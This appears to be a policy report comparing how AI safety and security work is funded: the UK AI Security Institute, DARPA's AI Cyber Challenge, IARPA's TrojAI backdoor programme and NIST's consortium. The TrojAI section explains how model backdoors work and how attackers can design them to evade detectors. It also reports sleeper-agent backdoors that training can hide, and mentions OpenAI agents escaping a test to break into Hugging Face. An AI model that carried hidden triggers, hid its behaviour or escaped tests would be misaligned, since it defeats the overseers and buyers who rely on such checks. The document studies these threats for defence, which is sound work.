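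The interruption was short, and the US government had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 11 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this.

The pressure to withdraw access came from the company's own government, not from the company's dislike of the institute's findings, and good relations with the company could not prevent it. The institute had no legal right to insist on access, and more money would not have helped because nobody could buy the model.

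The same thing could happen to the Biosecurity Lab. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order would make the lab's credits much less useful, though the lab could probably continue with older models. Nvidia's computing looks safer because British companies will provide it, but it cannot replace a model researchers are not allowed to use.

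Announcing the October package, Narayan said it would be too risky for Britain to rely entirely on technology built overseas, and the Treasury promised that the package would reduce this dependence. The money for British chip design and AI companies may eventually do so. For now, the Biosecurity Lab increases the dependence, though the alternative was to start without the best available models.

### Safeguards and independence

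The safeguards the institute describes apply mainly to grants. It assesses every application against the same criteria, outside experts review the full proposals, and no single company provides most of the money. These sensible protections leave OpenAI with little direct control over a funded project. The institute has no comparable protection for its access to unreleased models, which it needs for its main job.

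The same person can also hold roles at a public funder and one of the companies. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, the public research agency that helps to fund the Alignment Project, and in 2026 took a global lobbying role with Anthropic, another of its funders. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah asked what would prevent ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. The letter does not allege that Clifford influenced any grant.

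Some evidence suggests that the institute still speaks frankly. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written on 29 November, its directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, while stressing that they were highly uncertain. They wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

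An institute that simply served the companies would probably not have written this letter five weeks after two of them promised credits to a government lab. But a general warning is a weak test of independence, because some AI companies issue similar warnings and the letter also strengthens the case for the institute's own budget. A better test would be publishing an unfavourable report on one company's model just before its release, when that company would lose sales and the institute might lose access to the next model.

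A legal duty to submit models for testing would make the institute less dependent on goodwill. Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Narayan was preparing to argue that companies could not regulate themselves, but the legal changes the *Telegraph* expected Narayan to announce would not give the institute a right to test models. They would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Burnham has included independent verification among the principles for an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach at the G20 in 2027. Without American support, such an agreement would not cover most of the models the institute needs to see.

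## The US AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA set the problem and the rules, AI companies supplied models and credits, and teams from universities and companies competed for $29.5 million in prizes. DARPA paid most of this money only after seeing a team's system work, whereas Britain's institute awards grants based on proposals.

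The contest used AI for security but did not study the security of AI itself. CAICT's definition of AI security covers both, and they overlap because AI systems run on ordinary software. For instance, 360 found flaws in TensorFlow, a software library for building AI, with the kind of tool that DARPA wanted to improve.

DARPA chose open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it, but Woeste calls it drastically underfunded in *Hack to the Future*. This is a simple case of the spillover problem, because a repair helps every user, whoever pays for it.

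DARPA had used a prize for this purpose before, in its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, where automated systems attacked and defended programs written for a simplified operating system. Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team called ForAllSecure, scored highest, according to DARPA (2016). The AI Cyber Challenge moved to real software and added language models.

### Stages and money

Forty-two teams entered through either an open track or a track for small businesses. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company, reports receiving $1 million from DARPA before the main contest. Team Atlanta, the winner, entered through the open track and relied on its members' employers to give them time to take part.

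The seven best teams at the semifinal in August 2024 each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The final offered another $8.5 million: $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. The US health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

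Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the finalists to develop their systems, and Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) reports that the organisers also persuaded Anthropic to raise its usage limits more than fourfold. Without the increase, systems working on eight programs at once might have spent much of their time waiting for a model to answer.

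The final began in late June 2025, after three unscored practice rounds, and lasted about 143 hours. The organisers used the earlier stages to correct their rules. In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before its repair could count, which disadvantaged teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from all the teams.

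### Planted flaws and points

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the rules and results in *SoK*. They had access to the contest database and the finalists' code. Several belonged to Team Atlanta and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so their account is not independent.

The organisers took 24 real open-source projects and hid 63 flaws in private copies of the code. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past flaws, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw and its repair during training. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search a whole program. In the other 32, it had to check a set of recent changes, as a developer would before accepting new code. Systems could also earn points for finding real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and some challenges had no planted flaws.

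| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail, which proves the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from a code scanner | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking these submissions for the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A team that found and repaired a flaw immediately got 8 points before any points for a bundle, 6 of them for the repair. The organisers based the weights on how much of a developer's time each result would save, so a correct repair, which solves the problem, earned more than a proof that the problem exists.

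The organisers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. They multiplied the score by 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share of submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. Teams could therefore risk some wrong submissions, but would lose most of their score if nearly all were wrong.

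Before the final, DARPA (2025) announced that all finalists had agreed to release their systems as open-source software afterwards. The prize money was therefore partly a payment for public access to the systems. A security company that won could still sell services based on its system, but could not keep the contest version private.

### How the winner worked

Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. It divided the work by function rather than by institution. One sub-team found flaws in C programs, another found flaws in Java programs, and a third built a system for both languages. A fourth wrote repairs, and a fifth assessed scanner warnings. Members from the same institution could work on different sub-teams, as Georgia Tech doctoral students Andrew Chin and Jiho Kim did.

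The team's system, Atlantis, combined language models with conventional program analysis.

1. Fuzzing programs fed the software malformed inputs, as 360's tools did, and recorded which parts of the code they reached. Random inputs rarely get far if a program accepts only valid spreadsheets, for example, so a language model read the code and wrote scripts that generated suitable files.
2. Other models read the code for suspicious passages and tried to construct an input that would trigger a flaw. The fuzzing programs could use even a failed attempt as a starting point.
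3. When an input caused a crash, a central manager repeated the crash to confirm it and discarded duplicates.
4. Several repair agents with different designs drafted changes to the code. Atlantis rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer crashed it, and ran the project's own tests.
5. The manager submitted the results and linked each repair to the flaw it fixed.

The models could make creative proposals because conventional tools checked them. A bad guess in the second step wasted time but seldom led to a false report. Team Atlanta says that combining many approaches works only when there is a reliable way to judge the results.

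The sub-teams shared as little as possible so that a failure in one part would not stop the others. The two-language system produced 84 of the 118 inputs that passed verification, the C system 18 and the Java system 15. The specialised systems therefore contributed modestly, but they also provided a backup in case the two-language system failed.

That caution was justified. Hours before the final deadline, the team discovered that Atlantis would not repair any file with "fuzz" in its path, because of a rule the team had added to avoid changing test code. In the last trial, the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. If they had done the same in the final, Atlantis could not have repaired anything. The team fixed the error in time, though it later learned that none of the final projects had "ossfuzz" in their names.

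### The results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA first announced lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, because it had counted 70 planted flaws. Many news reports still carry those lower figures.

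Kim and colleagues give the scores and spending of each team.

| Team | Members | Flaws found | Score | Spent in the final | Final prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST, POSTECH | 43 | 392.8 | $103,300 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | US security company | 28 | 219.4 | $39,600 | $3 million |
| Theori | Researchers in the US and South Korea | 34 | 210.7 | $31,800 | $1.5 million |
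| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | University researchers | 28 | 153.7 | $75,400 | None |
| Shellphish | Three US universities | 28 | 135.9 | $57,800 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | University researchers | 41 | 105.0 | $39,800 | None |
| Lacrosse | Company researchers | 1 | 9.6 | $7,800 | None |

The ranking depended on reliability at least as much as on skill at finding flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug found only two fewer flaws than the winner but came sixth, mainly because an error in its submission software lost it most of its points for repairs. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, most likely because of the network analysis program Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte of disk space when a system built it for testing. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

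Strategy also affected the rankings. Theori lost 16 points to the accuracy penalty for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalty, it would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

The planted flaws were varied but often not difficult. Zhang and colleagues later tested standard methods on them under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given the input that caused the crash. The researchers estimate that a system applying such methods reliably throughout the final would have placed in the top three. Language models made the clearest difference when an input needed a complex format or a system had only recent changes to examine.

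DARPA put the average cost at $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's announcement does not define a task, and the $152 figure understates the cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent about $355,500 in the final and found planted flaws about 200 times in total, counting a flaw again for each team that found it. That is roughly $1,750 per find, still far less than some bounties, but it excludes staff time and the cost of developing the systems.

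### Real flaws

DARPA announced that the systems had also discovered 18 real flaws and repaired 11 of them. All 11 repairs were in Java programs, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. One of the flaws Atlantis found was in SQLite, a database program on billions of devices. SQLite crashed if a user named a certain setting without giving it a value, because it tried to read the missing value. Atlantis wrote and tested a repair in about 15 minutes.

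Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws, and Woeste reports that the security company Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates it received, though not all of them were security problems. Some fell outside what a project's maintainers treat as a threat, code changes had already removed others, and Google's testing service had already found one that the project had not yet fixed.

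Ada Logics verified the contest's findings before contacting maintainers, and in several cases also sent a fix. This checking was part of the contest's public value, because maintainers already receive too many poor reports. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

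### After the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, or $200,000 per finalist, for teams that put their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. The two agencies would pay only teams that could show they had deployed it, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). Axios adds that payment would come in stages and that the organisers had met regularly with more than 40 government agencies to discuss uses for the technology. It is unclear how much of the $1.4 million the teams have received.

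All seven teams released their code as promised, but more than half a year later Chin and colleagues found the systems largely unusable by anyone else, for three reasons. Each team had built its own version of the same basic services, such as tracking how much its models cost. Every system depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines there. An outsider also could not combine the best fuzzing program from one system with the best repair agent from another.

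Their judgement is a little harsh, because three teams had released versions that run on one computer and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, were also presenting their own remedy, OSS-CRS, a framework that runs different teams' systems on an ordinary computer, limits what each may spend on models and lets them exchange results. They adapted Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects.

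In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took in OSS-CRS. Georgia Tech (2026) says the move gives the project access to mentors, dedicated meetings of an OpenSSF working group and closer ties to maintainers. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta had by then used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects.

Two other teams have also produced useful results since the contest, according to Woeste:

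- FuzzingBrain, the system from the fourth-placed team, found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and had already repaired 36. OpenSSF now hosts this system too.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other programs.

Neither team won money in the final, so the ranking did not reliably predict which systems would be useful later. These results show that researchers kept using the systems to find flaws for others. There is less evidence that hospitals, utilities or software projects run the systems themselves.

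Much of the upkeep depended on donations from the winners. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its final prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the research and run Atlantis on open-source projects. This was more than the $1.4 million the government had set aside for adoption work by all seven teams. OpenAI added a donation and credits to Team Atlanta's gift.

### Overtaken by general models

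General coding agents soon became about as good at repairs as the contest systems. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech, reports tests of ten combinations of agents and models on the 63 planted flaws, using unmodified versions available in February 2026. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model and 43 for all seven finalists combined.

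The comparison with the finalists favors the general agents because they received an input that triggered each flaw. The contest systems first had to find the flaws while handling several programs at once. Even so, a team starting in 2026 would have much less reason to spend two years designing its own repair agents.

Much stronger models have appeared since February. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute to test hacking ability, according to Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The test measures attack, not repair, but the models' success suggests that the February results now understate what general models can do. In November OpenAI also announced a version of GPT-6 specialised for finding and repairing flaws, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting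 better performance — and safety guardrails*.

Companies have kept another part of the contest designs, the software that directs the models and checks their work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, argues that a generic coding agent pursues one hypothesis at a time and loses information as it works through a large program. It recommends using one model to find flaws and another to check them. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system that uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. The system helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows. Some members of Team Atlanta, including its leader, Taesoo Kim, now list Microsoft as an affiliation, though it is unclear whether they worked on this system.

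People are also still needed. Okta, an identity management company, got its best results when human experts and AI agents worked together, according to its *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026). In the Georgia Tech test, 20% to 40% of the repairs that passed every automated check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. The team found these errors by reading all 630 repairs by hand. Having another agent choose among three candidate repairs improved the results but did not eliminate the errors.

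The main difficulty is now repairing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026, and knew of repairs for only 97 of them, about 6%. DARPA was therefore right to value repair above discovery in the scoring rules. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, to help maintainers handle such reports. That is about nine times what DARPA and ARPA-H set aside for adoption of the competition's tools.

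### What the prize could and could not buy

A prize works well when the organiser can check the answers. Here, the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws and could test whether an input crashed a program. Seven teams could therefore try very different methods without first convincing a grant committee. FuzzingBrain's small team had AI write over 90% of its code, while Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive models and broke the work into simple steps. Researchers can still use the 63 flaws to measure newer models.

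The contest cannot show which methods worked best, because the organisers recorded data mainly to monitor the systems and calculate scores. A low score may reflect a weak method or a technical fault, such as a full disk. The rules also gave teams little reason to use open models. Adapting one was costly and uncertain, and about 94% of spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Software maintainers who wanted to use the teams' systems would often need a paid service from one of these companies.

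It is unclear how much of the research needed the prize, because Google and Microsoft were building similar tools on their own. There is stronger evidence that the university teams needed it. Arizona State University described the $2 million semifinal prize as the money that would let Shellphish, a team of 25, continue. Split equally, it would have given each member $80,000 for the year before the final, with nothing left for equipment.

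The 35 teams that did not reach the final received none of the $14 million in semifinal prizes. Some may have gained skills or products from the work, but they or their employers paid for it. Zhang and colleagues note that even the finalists risked burnout from two years of changing rules and fast-moving technology. Several teams lost much of their work to a technical fault. DARPA got more research than it paid for, but teams without savings or a supportive employer may not have been able to enter.

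The competition's design failed most clearly on upkeep. The organisers scored each system on what it could do in one week on their own cloud, so teams had little reason to make their systems cheap or easy for others to install. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate track with tight spending limits, and planning adoption with open-source projects from the start. DARPA could also have held back part of the main prize until an outsider had run the released system on a new program.

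Many problems in AI safety are harder to turn into a contest. Even in the AI Cyber Challenge, experts had to read the repairs to judge whether they were correct. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is deceiving its operators, and a team competing for $4 million would have a strong incentive to exploit the weaknesses of a poor test. Organisers can avoid this problem for some dangers by planting them. The US TrojAI programme did this with hidden backdoors in AI models, using research contracts and independent testing instead of a prize.

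## The US TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors in models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors hidden in AI models. The agency chose the problem, paid contractors to build detectors, and paid separate organisations to test them. The companies that develop and deploy leading AI models had little part in the programme.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in ordinary use, so the model can pass routine tests and still fail when the attacker presents the trigger.

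The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from a vendor or a public website and cannot check how it was trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers used in real attacks. Companies have little reason to buy protection against an attack they have never faced, but an intelligence agency has good reason to prepare for one, which helps to explain why a government had to lead.

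### Contractors and testers

Four organisations led the final teams: the chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton, and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. Researchers at Purdue, Indiana, Boston and several other universities did much of the work.

According to *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), the standards agency NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked with IARPA on the tests from the start. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories also supplied testers. The tests ran in rounds, and each round followed the same steps.

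1. The testers trained a set of models for one kind of task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models for the teams to study and kept the rest secret.
3. Each team submitted a detector, a program that examines a model and estimates the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, using a machine with no network connection.
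4. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. The team could try again about 12 hours later.
5. The testers ran detectors on a second secret set, the holdout models, to check whether teams had merely adapted to the first one.

The secrecy also prevented teams from studying the test models by hand, so the results showed what an automatic tool could find rather than what a skilled researcher could. Outsiders could enter the leaderboard too, though fewer did than IARPA had hoped.

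The testers produced 19,264 models in 27 sets, covering image recognition, text analysis, simulated robots and malware detection. Only 194 of the models, or 1%, were in the sets devoted to large language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters. The programme had no AI developers, but it still depended on one for this work, because the testers could not start on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

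Teams had fewer published models to learn from in later rounds. The first round had 1,000, while an April 2024 round on language models had 12. The smaller number was more realistic, since a buyer is unlikely to own hundreds of similar models labelled as clean or compromised.

### What a score means for a buyer

At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor received a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it a 99% chance received 4.6, although a buyer would have rejected the model either way. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme changed its main score.

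The new score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A buyer cannot predict the number of false alarms from AUC alone, because it also depends on where the buyer sets the threshold and how many models are compromised. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nine of the ten. The table assumes that the suspicion scores of clean and compromised models form two bell curves of equal width.

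| AUC | Compromised models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 of 10 | 698 of 990 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 9 of 10 | 295 of 990 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 9 of 10 | 147 of 990 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9 of 10 | 22 of 990 | 29% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.70 is nearly useless here because the agency would have to investigate about 700 models. With an AUC of 0.95, it would have to investigate only 156, but 147 of those would be clean and the detector would miss one compromised model.

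The same detector looks much better under TrojAI's test conditions, but only because backdoors are more common there. If 500 of the 1,000 models had backdoors, it would catch 450 and wrongly flag 74, so 86% of the flagged models would be compromised instead of 6%. A buyer who expects few backdoors needs a second, more accurate check for the models the detector flags.

### Two ways to find a backdoor

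In one family of methods, weight analysis, researchers look for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They take models already labelled clean or compromised, calculate statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and train a simple classifier on those statistics. Checking a new model is fast and does not require running it.

Weight analysis works especially well when the suspect model is a modified version of a known one, because the researcher can subtract the original's weights and examine what changed. It is harder when developers trained each model from scratch, because two such models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the pattern that reveals a backdoor appears in different places. Sorting the weights by size helps, and in one test on models that read handwritten digits, it raised the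 AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

The other family of methods, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger. A program repeatedly alters an input to find a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. If a small patch makes the model label almost any picture of a cat as a dog, the model probably has a backdoor. The buyer can inspect the patch as evidence, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

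In the first object detection round, existing tools took an average of 50 hours to search each model, and the time limit was 10 minutes. Purdue researchers built ODSCAN, a tool that finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising pairs of objects and parts of the image. They needed another method for text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted slightly. Their tool PICCOLO searches over weighted mixtures of words and then tests which words the model is most sensitive to.

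Trigger inversion existed before TrojAI. The programme's clearest contribution was to make such methods faster and test them on many kinds of model.

### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family in a selection of rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | | 0.91 |
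| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Detected objects, with more varied models | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Steered a simulated agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answered questions about a text | 0.97 | |
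| November 2023 | Spotted malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotted malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion did clearly better on the varied object detectors of February 2023, while weight analysis did better on the image classifiers of September 2022. The trigger inversion column also includes some related methods. In the July 2023 round, for example, SRI measured how strongly the agent's choices responded to small changes in what it saw, rather than searching for a trigger. Compromised agents did not treat lava as something to avoid.

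Network traffic was the hardest task in the table for both families. In the screening example, a score of about 0.7 would mean investigating most of the clean models.

The perfect score in April 2024 is less impressive than it looks because the secret test set contained only 12 models. The backdoors also used fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, which are easier to search for than a general change in behaviour.

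### Where the detectors failed

Many of the false alarms came from weaknesses that clean models had learned on their own, which the testers call natural trojans. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and a patch of grass can then change its answer much as a planted trigger would. Natural trojans can be worth finding because an attacker could exploit them too, but they make it hard to show that anyone tampered with the model.

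Detectors often did poorly outside the round they were built for. The testers ran entries from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, and several that had done well in their own round did badly. Entries from Peraton's joint team with Purdue generalised better with each round, so at least one team seems to have learned something lasting. NIST warned leaderboard users that a score applied only to the dataset tested.

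Most trigger inversion methods search for a small, consistent patch, so they can miss other kinds of trigger, such as a colour filter over the whole image. Contractors also found that an attacker who knows how the search works can design a backdoor to evade it.

Weight analysis worked less well as models grew. A large model has more weights than its task requires, and the traces of a backdoor can be spread thinly among them. Larger models also have more features to measure, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and those are expensive to make.

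The Software Engineering Institute also tested the detectors on backdoors that work only some of the time, which the testers had left out of the official rounds. Such backdoors are still useful to an attacker who can try a trigger many times. On models that answer questions, the detectors' median loss of AUC was under 0.05. On language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1.00 in the official round, but the results on 12 less reliable backdoors, again a small sample, varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing.

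### Removing a backdoor

After 2022 the programme also asked teams to repair compromised models, because discarding an expensive model is wasteful. The testers measured repairs by fidelity, the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of normal performance that remains:

fidelity = (success before − success after) / success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

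If a backdoor worked every time before the repair and 20% of the time afterwards, and accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, the fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Repairs worked well on image classifiers. SRI's best method compared the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images, corrected the new activity where necessary, and scored above 0.9. A simpler method, which only removed suspicious weights, scored 0.52.

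Language models were much harder to repair. On a December 2024 leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time on the compromised models. That is a small improvement on the 0.45 scored by NIST's example program, especially since a repair program earns full marks on a clean model by leaving it unchanged.

The programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, was more positive about distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Reese told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that distillation was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

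### Language models after the main rounds

Purdue's method for language models, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue it with unusual certainty once given the first word. BAIT therefore tries each possible first word and measures how confidently the model continues. Across 125 models, including three OpenAI models accessible only through the company's fine-tuning service, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

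BAIT would probably miss a backdoor with no fixed response. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built such a backdoor, which made a model write insecure code when its prompt stated a certain year. Standard safety training did not remove it, and training against bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the problem. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

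Another approach is to watch for a backdoor while the model is running. The Software Engineering Institute trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of 40 language models. It detected when a backdoor was active with a median AUC of 0.993, usually by the fourth of 32 layers. However, to train the probe, the researchers needed examples of each trigger, which a buyer would not have. They also tried an interpretability method that learns a model's internal features without labelled examples, but could not isolate a feature for the backdoor they studied.

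Removing backdoors also still produces uneven results. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a backdoor defence contest, used a score out of 100 that combined usefulness and protection on each of six tasks. The winner averaged 91 but scored 76 on its weakest task, and the runner-up scored 68 on the same task.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for them. The perfect scores of April 2024 are hard to reconcile with this view, and are better read as results for small models with simple backdoors. The subjects the researchers leave to future research include larger models, reasoning models and AI agents.

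### Credible tests on laboratory models

The strongest part of TrojAI's design was the separation between the teams and the testers, who had not entered the contest and used models the teams had never seen. After the first round, several teams also met the target on the holdout models, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). The testers later examined three sets of entries from the fourth round and often found better scores on the published models than on the secret ones. But scores on the leaderboard models were not much better than on the holdout models, so the teams had not extracted the answers by submitting repeatedly. CAICT's shared test of Chinese models has no comparable separation.

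Paying several teams was also worthwhile. The testers got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining those from a single team. Contracts suited this problem better than a prize would have because some approaches were bound to fail.

The tests' weakness was that half the models were compromised, their backdoors nearly always had to work reliably, and most of the models were far smaller than those people now use. The testers had good reasons for each choice, since they had to train thousands of models and know whether each one had a backdoor. But a bank or ministry cannot tell from the scores how well a detector would work on a commercial model. An AI developer could have helped by letting the testers plant backdoors in private copies of a larger model.

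DARPA's GARD programme, which dealt with inputs that fool a sound model, had closer links to users. At the launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of markings on a stop sign that make a self-driving car read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Intel led one of the teams, as prime contractor for a four-year project with Georgia Tech. GARD also produced a public testbed called Armory and improved an existing open-source toolbox, so that developers could test their defences against known attacks, according to DARPA (2021). In March 2024 the agency passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The handover gave one office responsibility for the tools, but it does not prove that anyone uses them.

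It is less clear who will use TrojAI's work. In 2025, Reese hoped it would lead to a commercial antivirus product for AI models, but could not say whether any of the teams would start companies. Researchers can still access the programme's public models and test results. NIST later worked directly with AI companies.

Reese and colleagues make three main recommendations to organisations that use AI. The first is to have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use. The second is to combine several protections, including checks on where data and models came from, input filters, and monitoring after deployment. The third is to invest in research on new defences, because the present ones will not keep up with larger models.

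These are sensible, but the first requires detectors that an ordinary security team can run and trust. IARPA could have learned more about this by asking a site that hosts public models, such as Hugging Face, to try the best detectors on new uploads. Even a short trial would have shown how many false alarms the detectors raised and whether anyone had time to investigate them.

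## The US standards agency's AI consortium and centre

NIST, the US standards agency that tested TrojAI's detectors, also runs a consortium and a small centre that deal with AI more broadly. The consortium is open to almost any organisation with relevant skills, and the centre tests leading companies' models. Both began under President Biden with "safety" in their names and dropped the word under President Trump. Companies take part in both voluntarily.

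### A consortium open to almost anyone

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The next day, NIST (2023) called for organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute. Work began in January 2024, and more than 200 members had joined by the official launch that February. According to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, they were to help write guidelines on simulated attacks on AI systems, tests of what models can do, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

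The first membership list, which NIST (2024) published at the launch, included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, American University's business school and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, was a provisional member. This breadth helps in writing standards because a bank or a union may notice problems that an AI developer would miss, and organisations are more likely to accept rules they helped to write.

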